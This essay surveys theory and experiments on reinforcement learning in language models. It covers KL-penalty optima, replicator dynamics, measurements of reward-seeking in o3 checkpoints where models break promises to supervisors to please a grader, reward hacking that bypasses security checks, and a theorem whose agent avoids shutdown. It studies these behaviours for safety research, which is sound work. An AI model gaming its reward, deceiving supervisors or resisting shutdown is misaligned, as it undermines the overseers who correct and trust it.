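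The rest of the disagreement is about which theorems are worth a year of someone's time, and it could remain even if Skalse and Ngo agreed that every theorem was true. Skalse wants assurance about systems too powerful to be verified by testing alone, which makes a worst case worth ruling out even if it hardly ever occurs. Ngo wanted to understand the agents that training is likely to produce, and the same worst case is a distraction from that.

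Skalse and Ngo would also look for different evidence. A result showing that a reward-learning method tolerates realistic mistakes about human psychology would support Skalse's programme, even if it predicted nothing about any particular network. It wouldn't persuade Ngo, who asked for reasons to think a simplified model improves people's understanding of limited agents. The effective horizon meets that standard for the speed of learning, but a theory that predicted how networks behave in new situations equally well would be a much stronger answer.

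Ngo's most serious charge, that the theory makes people reason worse, could be tested on researchers. Someone could train a set of new agents, ask researchers who have and haven't studied the theorems to predict what the agents will do, and compare the two groups' accuracy.

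## What can simple theory say about reinforcement learning on pretrained language models?

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. We can describe this as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The policy is the model, which gives a probability for every next token. The reward usually comes at the end, when a person, another model or a program scores the finished answer.

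If answers have a maximum length, the number of states is finite, so a table could in principle store a value for each. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, the table would need about 10⁴⁹⁵ rows per prompt for the last token alone. Training visits almost none of these states twice, so theorems that require infinitely many visits to every state don't help. Unlike the tabular learners, a pretrained model starts with a probability for every answer, though most of these are tiny. Its behaviour after reinforcement learning depends on those starting probabilities and on how each update generalises to texts that training never produced.

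This MDP is simpler than a gridworld in one respect, because a text only gets longer and never returns to an earlier state. If the model answers each prompt in one go, theorists can treat the whole answer as a single action, and most of the theory below does this. This approach works better for a model that solves maths problems than for one that runs commands and reads the results, because those results depend on the world as well as the model.

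### What a KL penalty allows

Developers often train a language model to earn reward without moving too far from its reference policy. For a single prompt, the usual objective is

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an answer, r(y) is its reward, and E_π is the average over the answers that policy π gives. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the same answers. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty.

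We can find the best policy exactly. Multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by a constant Z so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the only optimum. This proof doesn't require a table, and it holds for any language model that can represent π*.

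Suppose the reference policy gives a bad answer with a probability of one in a million, and a flaw in the reward gives this answer 1 and every other answer 0. The optimum depends on β as follows:

| β | odds of the bad answer multiplied by | probability of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | about 7 in a million |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | 1.6 million | 62% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

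A developer who tested a few thousand answers at β = 0.5 would probably never see the bad one, but at β = 0.05 the optimal policy gives it almost every time. Most of the change happens between β = 0.1 and β = 0.05.

The change is this abrupt because a KL penalty is small even for behaviour that is very rare under the reference model. If the reference model gives an answer with probability p, a policy that always gives it has a divergence of log(1/p), which is 13.8 for one in a million and only 20.7 for one in a billion. For a one-in-a-million bad answer, the penalty for always giving it is about 0.69 when β is 0.05, less than the reward of 1, and about 6.9 when β is 0.5. The χ² penalties used against reward hacking grow with the probability ratio itself, so they are far larger for the same change.

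### Large errors and uncertain references

A reward between 0 and 1 limits how much the model can gain from a flaw, but a learned reward can contain much larger errors. Suppose a few absurd answers have a measured reward of a million and a combined reference probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that gives one of these answers once in a thousand prompts raises its average measured reward by 1,000, with a KL divergence from the reference of only about 0.02. It behaves as before on the other 99.9% of prompts, so its true usefulness hardly changes.

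This depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. If measured rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.02 could raise the average by at most 0.2. Kwa and co-workers proved a general version of this contrast in 2024. When the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors don't become rare quickly enough, some policies get arbitrarily high measured reward but are no more useful than the reference policy. When the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty can produce real improvement. Developers can therefore check the tails of their reward models. Kwa and co-workers did this for existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors.

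Another problem is that the reference policy is only a prediction of what a trusted person would write. A careful predictor leaves some probability for things it has never seen, especially in unfamiliar situations, so it may give a one-in-a-million probability to an action that the person would never take. The KL penalty depends on the predictor's probability, not the person's. Cohen and co-workers proved in 2024 that, for an idealised predictor, a KL limit can therefore fail to control a capable agent. They also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that this problem is plausibly relevant in practice, although the systems of the time were too weak to show the exact failure.

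Both results assume that the agent is good at finding high-reward behaviour, which is the assumption Ngo objected to in the power-seeking theorems. But they apply it only to the reward that developers use in training, and they assume nothing about the agent's goals.

### Safety under verifiable rewards

Many developers now train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as maths problems with a known solution or code with tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLVR makes a model less safe.

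Their theory groups answers into a finite number of paths, or patterns of generation. Each path has a fixed probability of success, g, and a fixed probability of being safe, s. Training changes how often the model takes each path but not what happens on it. The KL-penalised optimum then multiplies the reference probability of each path by w = exp(g/β) and rescales. The resulting change in the safety rate has a magnitude of at most

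| Cov(s, w) | / E[w]

where the covariance and the average are taken over the reference policy's paths. This is essentially the covariance equation of Soubki and colleagues, applied to the whole of training in one jump. If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and training leaves the safety rate unchanged.

For example, suppose half of the reference model's attempts at a coding task pass the tests, and 90% of both the passing and the failing attempts are safe. After training with β at 0.1, nearly all attempts pass and 90% are still safe. Suppose instead that only 80% of passing attempts are safe, because some bypass a security check, while all failing attempts are safe. The reference model is still safe 90% of the time, but the trained model is safe only 80% of the time.

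The theorem therefore depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. Verifying answers with a program doesn't make that assumption true. In reward hacking, the unsafe path is the one that scores well, so independence fails in the cases that worry safety researchers most.

Cho and colleagues also prove a bound for cases where independence fails. Training can't change the safety rate by more than √χ², where χ² measures the divergence between the trained and reference policies. This bound is informative only when training changes the model fairly little. In the coding example, χ² is about 1, so the bound is 100 percentage points, which is no restriction. If training raised the success rate from 10% to nearly 100%, the bound would be about 300 points.

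Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on five sets of harmful or provocative prompts, ranging from 40 to 1,000 prompts each. They report that RLVR on maths and coding improved the models' reasoning while maintaining or improving their safety. This is useful evidence about ordinary training on maths and code, and it counts against a common expectation that fine-tuning erodes safety.

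But it is hard to say that the theorem explains the result. The theorem treats each prompt separately, as a table does each state. Requests for hate speech don't appear in maths training and earn no reward, so according to the theorem the model's answers to them don't change. In a real network, the same parameters produce the answers to maths problems and to these requests, so maths training could change how the model responds to both. The experiments suggest that the training didn't do much harm here. The reason must have something to do with how these models generalise, which the theorem leaves out.

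### How a trait spreads

The KL-penalised optimum describes where training would end, not how it gets there. For the path itself, theorists often start from the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how strategies spread through a population. Let p be the fraction of a model's answers that show some trait. Let Δ (delta) be the average reward of answers with the trait minus the average reward of answers without it. Then

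dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δ

The trait spreads slowly when it is rare, because few answers show it, and slowly again when it is nearly universal. The odds of the trait are p/(1 − p), and the rate at which the logarithm of the odds changes with p is 1/[p(1 − p)]. Multiplying this by dp/dt cancels the first two factors:

d/dt log[ p/(1 − p) ] = Δ

So the log-odds rise at a constant rate while Δ stays the same. If Δ is 1, a trait that starts in one in a million answers takes about 9.2 units of time to reach 1% of answers and another 9.2 to reach 99%, so a developer who checked the model halfway through would find the trait in only 1% of answers.

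Stopping the replicator equation at time t, without any penalty, gives the same probabilities as the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1/t, because the equation multiplies the odds by exp(Δt) and the optimum multiplies them by exp(Δ/β). In the example with the bad answer, the probability of that answer is still near 7 in a million at t = 2, but reaches 99.8% by t = 20.

According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the replicator equation is the limit of several standard learning rules as their steps become very small. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar equation, with random noise added, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). There, an answer becomes more common only if its advantage exceeds a threshold set by its competitors. A correct but less general method can therefore become rarer, even though the checking program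 marks it as correct.

The constant rate doesn't hold for every algorithm. Suppose a learner has one adjustable score for each of two options and follows the plain policy gradient. The log-odds of the favoured option then rise at a rate of 2p(1 − p)Δ, which is tiny when p is. A trait with an advantage of 1 would take about 500,000 units of time to go from one in a million to a half, compared with about 14 under the replicator equation. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also finds that the starting policy matters a great deal, with "rich-get-richer" dynamics in training. A rare bad behaviour could stay rare enough to be harmless under one update rule and take over under another, even if both rules have the same optimum.

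Training also can't directly reinforce a behaviour until the model produces it. If a behaviour has a probability of one in a million and a training run samples 100,000 answers, there is only about a 10% chance that it appears at all. This makes the 99.8% in the earlier table somewhat less worrying. But a network could also learn the behaviour indirectly, by generalising from other answers that the reward reinforces.

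### Measuring selection in a real model

Researchers can measure how a trait spreads without assuming a particular equation for training. Soubki and colleagues sample answers from one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training, and compute how much more or less likely the next checkpoint is to give each answer. They then use their covariance equation to estimate how much the trait changes between the two checkpoints. Repeating this through the run and adding up the estimates gives the total change.

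They tried it on the model that learned to follow hints, which has about half a billion parameters. Each training run had 100 updates, each using 16 new arithmetic questions with eight answers per question. They varied the accuracy of the hints from 10% to 90%, with three runs at each level. Their running total closely matched direct measurements from separate samples of answers.

The equation needs a second term if the trait is inside the network, such as how strongly the network represents some concept as it writes. This is because training may change how the network represents the concept even when it writes the same answer. Soubki and colleagues avoided the second term by training only the later layers and measuring the trait in an earlier layer that stayed fixed, but developers who train every layer would have to include it.

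These measurements account for changes only after they have happened, but some evidence suggests that long-range prediction is possible. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) studied eight language models and seven training algorithms. A single dominant component of the parameter changes recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This component grew almost linearly, so the final update could be extrapolated from early checkpoints. The result gives some hope of describing training with a few variables, but it concerns reasoning performance, and a safety-relevant trait might depend on the remaining components.

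### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, uses an extended replicator equation to study when reinforcement learning would favour reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model habitually reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that reasoning. Training doesn't have to produce such a model, since a network need not represent reward at all. In the extreme case, it could memorise a table of good actions for every training task.

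The model sorts each attempt at a task into one of two types, with or without reward-seeking reasoning, and gives each type its own skill, meaning how well such attempts score. Three quantities then determine what happens:

- The skill gap is the difference between the two skills. It plays the part of Δ, so reward-seeking becomes more common while its skill is higher.
- Learnability is how fast each skill improves with practice. A type of attempt gets more practice when the model makes it more often.
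- Transfer is how much training in one environment changes behaviour in another. Both the habit of reward-seeking and the two skills can transfer.

Both skills can eventually reach the same maximum, at which point neither type of attempt has an advantage and the proportions stop changing. The outcome therefore depends on how the proportions change before then. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage and the task-specific skill doesn't catch up quickly enough, or if the two start equal and the reward-seeking skill improves much faster.

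A simplified calculation shows why the number of environments matters. Suppose 1% of attempts are reward-seeking at first, and reward-seeking has an advantage of 0.2 that lasts for 10 units of time, until the other skill catches up. The log-odds of reward-seeking rise by 0.2 × 10 = 2, which takes it to about 7% of attempts, where it stays. Now suppose there are 101 such environments, and each also raises the log-odds in every other by 4% of 2, or 0.08. The total rise in each environment is then 2 + 100 × 0.08 = 10, which takes reward-seeking to more than 99%.

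This calculation assumes that the task-specific skills don't transfer. If they do, they catch up sooner and reward-seeking has an advantage for less time. *Physics of RL* predicts more generally that more diverse training favours reward-seeking if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the task-specific skills. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to overtake the task-specific skills. The boundary between where it does and doesn't overtake them is nearly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales. The same pattern appeared in simulations where transfer depended on how similar the environments were.

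The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that transfer from different environments simply adds up, that every attempt falls into one of two types, and that getting better at a task without reward-seeking doesn't help a reward-seeking attempt. Relaxing the last assumption would probably make reward-seeking more likely, since a model that reasons about its reward still has to do the task. The post also advises against taking the details of its theoretical model too seriously, or analysing it much further, until experiments have confirmed some of its features.

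One reader concluded that generalising across environments does not separate reward-seeking from task-specific skill, because arithmetic probably generalises well too. By the same reasoning, varied training should favour anything general that improves the score, including many abilities that developers want. Whether it favours reward-seeking depends on whether reward-seeking scores better than competent, honest work. It may well do so when the grader has predictable flaws, but may not when the grader is accurate. The same reader wanted the theoretical model to account for how hard each skill is to acquire. This would favour reward-seeking if it could replace many separate skills, and count against it if it worked only alongside them.

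*Physics of RL* proposes testing its assumptions on small, purpose-built language models. Researchers would first choose tasks on which reasoning about the grader helps, and fine-tune a model to do this often enough for training to reinforce it. They would then train on one task at a time to test whether larger skill gaps make reward-seeking spread faster, and on many tasks at once to test whether it can win from a lower starting point. Starting with small models is sensible because if a prediction failed in a frontier model, researchers would not know which of the many assumptions was wrong.

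### A framework for training pressures

In December 2026, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues published a more general framework, the Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Apollo Research tests AI models for deception and related behaviour, and the co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They describe the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training as measurable quantities. They aim to replace qualitative arguments about which traits training will favour, and to identify the pressure behind a bad trait so that developers can address it.

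Much like *Physics of RL*, the framework predicts that more varied training with a fixed amount of computing power should favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Holding computing power fixed matters because a developer who adds environments will often train for longer too, and longer training could spread reward-seeking even without more variety.

The researchers report that they verified the decomposition on language models with several training pipelines, which is a stronger connection to practice than a toy model alone can offer. But showing that a set of measured pressures accounts for a change in a trait doesn't confirm the prediction about variety. Confirming that prediction requires training otherwise similar models on narrower and broader sets of tasks. A developer would most like to know whether pressures measured early in a large training run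 predict which traits the finished model will have. Correct accounting at each step doesn't guarantee that they do, because the pressures can change as the model learns.

### Reward-seeking in o3

Testing any of these predictions requires a way to measure reward-seeking. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims to please the grader behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

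Researchers fine-tune two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one experiment, the first copy's documents describe a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then face a task that they can complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The first copy should break the promise more often if the model follows its grader, and the second should do so more often if it follows its developers.

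The researchers used fine-tuning because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test and respond with whatever it thinks the tester wants. They applied the method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. These are the rates at which the copies broke the promise, with about 300 samples for each figure:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
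|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% |
| late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The early figures call for some caution because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint keep its promise more often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so many documents about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. This could lower both copies' rates of breaking the promise without affecting the main comparison between them, since both were trained on the same amount of text about honesty.

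A second experiment used coding habits with no moral significance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints increasingly favoured the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the results stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at learning from the documents, since that should have affected every pair of authorities.

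The researchers also tested versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the unmodified model and 86 in a version that others had trained to cheat on tests.

These results show that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking in a large model, which is only an assumption in the toy models. They don't test the prediction about variety, because they compare different amounts of training within one run, not training on different ranges of tasks. They also measure the difference in behaviour between two copies with opposite beliefs, whereas p in the replicator equation is the fraction of attempts that contain reward-seeking reasoning. Fitting the equation to o3 would require a way to convert one into the other.

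The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a December 2026 course project that tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. This is consistent with the toy models, in which a model trained for less time, on fewer kinds of task or with better graders should become less reward-seeking. But a positive result would have been just as consistent with them. Until someone measures the skill gap and the amount of transfer in both language models, neither result is a strong test of the theory.

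### Goals in unfamiliar environments

All these models of training describe how common a trait becomes on tasks like those in training. For safety, researchers also need to know what an agent will pursue when its environment changes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this in mazes where the agents see only pixels. They trained 298 neural network agents with one or two stages of PPO, and in each stage the agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs that included new colours and shapes, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

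Nothing in training determined how the agents should choose between unfamiliar objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. For each agent trained without a distracting second object, Brown and Young fitted a single score to each object. In about 90% of the pairs held out from the fitting, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. This is further evidence against the assumption in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem that training picks at random among the goals compatible with it.

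Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. Agents often kept valuing what they had learned to value in the first stage of training, even when the second stage no longer rewarded it. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For instance, an agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings can already find the second goal by its colour, so it has little need to learn about rings. Reversing the order of training could therefore produce noticeably different preferences.

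Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model of training that they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network with a few variables that determine which objects the agent prefers, and adjusts those variables in the direction that increases the training reward. Given only a description of the training stages, the model predicted the agents' preferences accurately, including for types of training that the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

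This is close to what Ngo asked for, a simple theory that predicts how a network generalises. But it covers only small networks and objects with two obvious features, and nobody knows the corresponding features for a language model. The finding that early values persist is still relevant, because a language model goes through several stages of training before reinforcement learning starts. If language models generalise the same way, developers can't predict their goals from the final reward alone.

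A theorem about linear control suggests that safe behaviour may be especially hard to generalise. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that steers a simple physical system and receives a description of its task. They compare the best controller for an agent that can ignore disturbances with the best safe controller, which must withstand the worst disturbances. They prove that in many cases the safe controller is more sensitive to the task, so a small change in the task can require a much larger change in how the agent acts. Examples from similar tasks are then a less useful guide.

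The predicted difference appeared in simulations of the linear system, in a neural network that flew a simulated quadcopter, and in a Llama-3.2 language model that managed customer records. In each case, the agent could imitate a safe teacher about as easily as an unsafe one on its training tasks, but on new tasks it was considerably worse at imitating the safe teacher. The agents learned from demonstrations, so neither the theorem nor the experiments establish the same result for reinforcement learning. If the result holds there too, a developer who sees a model carry its skills over to a new task can't assume that its safe behaviour has also carried over.

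## When is a new theorem about a simple learner worth proving?

Ngo, Turner and Skalse argued mostly about whole research programmes. Someone with a single theorem in mind needs a narrower test, and their debate suggests five questions to ask before starting on the proof:

| Question | Who raised it |
|---|---|
| Which assumption carries the proof, and does it hold in practice? | Ngo, about convergence theorems, and Castro, about the match between mathematics and code |
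| Is the result a guarantee, a counterexample or a definition? | added here |
| Does it name a quantity that someone can measure in a language model? | van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, who made this an aim of their framework |
| What observation would refute its prediction? | Skalse, about inverse reinforcement learning |
| Would an experiment answer the question more cheaply? | added here |

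How much the other answers matter depends partly on whether the result is a guarantee, a counterexample or a definition. Whether the assumptions hold matters most for a guarantee. Someone who offers a counterexample has to show that the case isn't too contrived to care about, and a definition is worth having only if somebody can use it.

An observation can refute the claim that a theorem describes some real system, but not the theorem itself. The proposer therefore has to state that claim separately and say which system it covers.

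### A proposal about irreversible actions

A researcher might propose to prove that a tabular learner penalised for irreversible actions never enters a state it cannot leave. The motive is sensible, since an agent that deletes the only copy of a company's records can't make up for it by doing better next time.

For optimal policies, the proof takes a few lines. Call a state the agent can't leave a trap. Suppose that every reward is between 0 and 1, that entering a trap costs a penalty c, and that each action always has the same result. Suppose also that the agent can always stay out of the traps if it chooses to. An agent that enters a trap gets at most

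1 + γ + γ² + … − c = 1/(1 − γ) − c

from then on, while an agent that stays out gets at least 0. If c is greater than 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99, entering a trap is always the worse choice and no optimal policy does it.

The word "never" depends on the assumption that actions have fixed results. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 but drops the agent into a trap once in 1,000 tries, and the only alternative gives no reward. With a penalty of 200 for falling in, the risky action still averages 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 per try. An optimal agent therefore repeats the action until it falls in, after 1,000 tries on average.

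### Where the proof needs a table

The researcher would use the convergence theorem for Q-learning to extend a result about optimal policies to a learner. The theorem requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the actions that lead into a trap, so the researcher has to return the learner to the start each time it enters one. This is easy in a simulator but impossible in the case of the deleted records.

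If training uses resets, the learner enters traps repeatedly, and a guarantee that it never enters them applies only to the final policy. Without resets, the convergence theorem doesn't apply, and the learner may stay permanently in the first trap it finds. A designer who could list the traps in advance could block the moves that lead to them, which would leave little to prove.

The proof also relies on separate table entries. With a table, falling off one ledge teaches a robot nothing about the others, so in a building with 1,000 ledges it has to fall off every one to learn to avoid them all. A network can do better or worse. Suppose a robot's network can't distinguish stepping off a kerb from stepping off a ledge, so it gives both the same value. Each step down earns 1, and one in 1,000 is off a ledge and incurs an additional penalty of 200. Ignoring later rewards, the shared value that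 best fits this experience is the average, 0.8, and the robot walks off the ledge. In a table, the entry for the ledge would be −199.

The penalty here is twice what the theorem requires. The arithmetic is the same as for the risky action, because a robot that can't tell a ledge from a kerb treats the harm at a ledge as a chance bad outcome at a kerb.

A worse problem, unrelated to tables, is that the researcher could prove the theorem correctly and still have described an agent nobody wants. In the power-seeking theorems, the usual example of a state the agent can't leave is shutdown, so a learner with the proposed property would avoid being switched off wherever it could. The definition fails for a language model that writes a single answer. Its text never returns to an earlier state, so every token is irreversible, and the only state it can't leave is the finished answer. A model that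 never entered such a state would never stop writing.

### A version that could turn out to be wrong

A better project would start by changing the definition. An action could count as irreversible if a fixed recovery procedure fails to undo its effects, for example if restoring last night's backup doesn't bring the records back. Shutdown would no longer count if the operator can restart the agent. Researchers can also measure irreversibility in a language-model agent by letting it act and then running the recovery procedure.

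The project should also replace "never" with a claim about how large the penalty has to be. Let f be the fraction of similar-looking actions that do irreversible harm, and let g be the gain from each action. A learner that treats all of these actions alike values them at g − fc, so it stops only when

c > g/f

If g is 1 and one action in ten is harmful, the penalty has to exceed 10. If one in 1,000 is harmful, it has to exceed 1,000. The same thresholds apply to a policy-gradient learner that has a single probability of acting in all the similar cases, because the average reward for acting is the same. A learner that values every case separately, as a table does, only needs a penalty just above 1, however rare the harm is.

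Researchers could test this by training small language models on simulated database tasks. They would vary the penalty and the share of deletions that no backup can undo, and record the penalty at which each model stops making these harmful deletions. If a network confuses harmful deletions with harmless ones, this penalty should rise about tenfold each time the harmful ones become ten times rarer. If the penalty stays flat, the network is telling them apart and the prediction is wrong. A smaller rise would measure how much the network confuses them.

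The researchers would first have to check whether the training code clips rewards, because clipping would make a penalty of 1,000 the same as a penalty of 1. They would also have to make sure that every model is trained on enough harmful cases, or they might mistake a lack of training for confusion.

The mathematics in this version is one line of algebra, and nearly all the work is in the experiment. That is acceptable, because the original theorem would have taken longer to write up and been less informative about any system that people use.

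### The cheap experiment

Experiments have already answered part of this question. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested language models on several of DeepMind's safety gridworlds. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it straight ahead leaves it stuck in a corner and earns 45 points, while a reversible push takes a little longer and earns 43. A score hidden from the agent takes 10 points off for the stuck box.

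The agents received a warning when a step had been dangerous, but no reason. After every three attempts, the model wrote itself a new set of rules. Three rounds of this took 12 model calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both learned to make the reversible push in the typical run, though one of Claude's three runs ended with the box in the corner. Agents that saw their reward but no warnings kept pushing the box into the corner. Gallego found similar results when the same problems appeared as office tasks, including a database migration.

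These experiments take far less work than a year of proofs, but they address a different question from the redesigned proposal. Nobody retrained the models, so the results don't show how large a training penalty has to be. The warnings came from a program with built-in information about which actions were dangerous, and false alarms on 10% of the harmless steps were enough to lower Claude's hidden score on the box board back to 35, the score for the irreversible push.

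Answers from experiments on language models also go out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They judged that 44% had expired, meaning at most a fifth of the original effect remained, and that another 34% had weakened. In one of the original studies, 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake, but recent models rarely invent them.

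This is a limited reason to value theory. A theorem stays true, but the claim that it describes current models can become outdated like any other finding. Many of the outdated findings were about mistakes that better models no longer make, and a theorem about the incentives in a training objective doesn't depend on those mistakes.

### Theory of the typical case

The redesigned proposal depends on how similar two situations look to the learner. A table can't represent that similarity, but the RL perceptron, a network model from Patel and colleagues, can. The model shows what theorists can gain by studying what usually happens instead of what is guaranteed.

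Their learner, the student, makes each yes-or-no choice by weighting the numbers in its input and checking whether the total is positive. A second network, the teacher, uses different weights to define the right choice. The student may have 900 weights, but its average progress depends on only two numbers: the overall size of its weights and their overlap with the teacher's. Together these give the angle φ (phi) between the two sets of weights. For random inputs, the student makes the right choice with probability 1 − φ/180°, so if it has to get T choices right to earn its reward, it succeeds with probability

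(1 − φ/180°)ᵀ

Before training, the angle is about 90° and the student chooses correctly half the time. If it needs 12 correct choices in a row, it earns a reward about once in 4,096 attempts. It earns the reward in 3% of attempts at 45° and 28% at 18°. Learning therefore starts very slowly while rewards are rare and speeds up later. In simulations with 900 inputs and 12 choices, the average reward closely followed the curve the equations predicted.

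Unlike the convergence theorem for Q-learning, these equations cover all of training, not just its limit. Patel and colleagues also used them to work out how the learning rate and the number of choices per attempt should change during training, and found that punishing failed attempts doesn't always help.

In return, they gave up most of what makes an action irreversible. The student's choices don't affect what it sees next, so their model has no traps. The student can draw only one straight boundary between yes and no, and the equations become exact only as the number of inputs grows without limit. The equations also describe averages, which is a drawback if the concern is a single disastrous action in a million.

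For the proposal about irreversible harm, a theorist could accept these losses and treat the harm as a large negative reward at the end of an attempt. By giving the harmless and harmful cases partly overlapping inputs, the theorist could then calculate penalties for learners between the two extremes of separating the cases completely and not separating them at all. A developer couldn't measure the angle in a language model, because nobody can read the teacher's weights out of a real task, but the prediction about penalties would still be testable.

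### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, the work of finding a proof was a good reason to be selective about theorems, but that reason is disappearing. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions word of a proof obtained through Anthropic's model Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Most safety theorems about tabular learners follow from standard results by short arguments, so a system that can help with the Riemann hypothesis should be able to prove them with little difficulty.

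Some of the five questions are easier to answer when AI systems can produce proofs quickly. A researcher who wants to know which assumption a proof depends on can drop the assumptions one at a time and ask an AI system for either a new proof or a counterexample. For the proposal about traps, this would quickly turn up the action that fails once in 1,000 tries. Researchers would also lose less time on failed ideas, since they could try 20 definitions of irreversibility in the time it once took to work through one.

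But Lean checks only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. It would accept the original theorem about traps without indicating that the theorem describes an agent that avoids shutdown. Someone still has to notice that, and to decide whether an MDP is a reasonable model of a database agent. If anything, this judgement matters more when proofs are easy to produce, because there will be many more true theorems than anybody has time to read.

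### Can AI choose the question too?

If AI systems could also judge which research is worth doing, this remaining effort would fall too. The most direct evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt confident.

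The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. The margin of error was about 10 percentage points either way. Nearly every other model did about as well as guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, and found that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. There is no sign of the rapid progress seen in mathematics, though there are too few pairs to show that models have got worse.

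The researchers found the task hard too, agreeing with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. The figure of 77% applies to pairs chosen because the preferences were clear. One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models could form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models had few tokens and no web search. The proposals were for experiments, so the result applies to theorems only by analogy.

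Studies in other fields disagree about which part of research AI models do poorly. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had Claude Opus 5.5 plan experiments for eight AI research tasks while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. This result fits Hall and Myers's finding, because the research problems were set in advance.

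*IdeaTaste* (2026) found evidence to the contrary. It compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models, based on the literature up to 2025, with what the same research communities published in 2026. The proposals used the communities' tasks and methods but rarely matched their concrete approaches. The study measured how closely the proposals resembled later work, which may not have been the work most worth doing. Still, choosing a definition of irreversibility is more like finding a concrete approach than picking a topic, so it could be hard for current models even if they can recognise that irreversible harm is important.

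### The empirical competitor

AI has also made experiments easier to run, so a theorem has to compete with more of them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one a failure to reduce, such as deception or flattery. Each researcher searches the literature, proposes a training method, trains a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and uses the model's safety benchmark scores to decide what to try next.

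The automated researchers' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures studied while largely preserving the models' general abilities. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop their own methods for the same benchmarks, but these did less well. Starting the automated researchers from the human ideas didn't improve their results.

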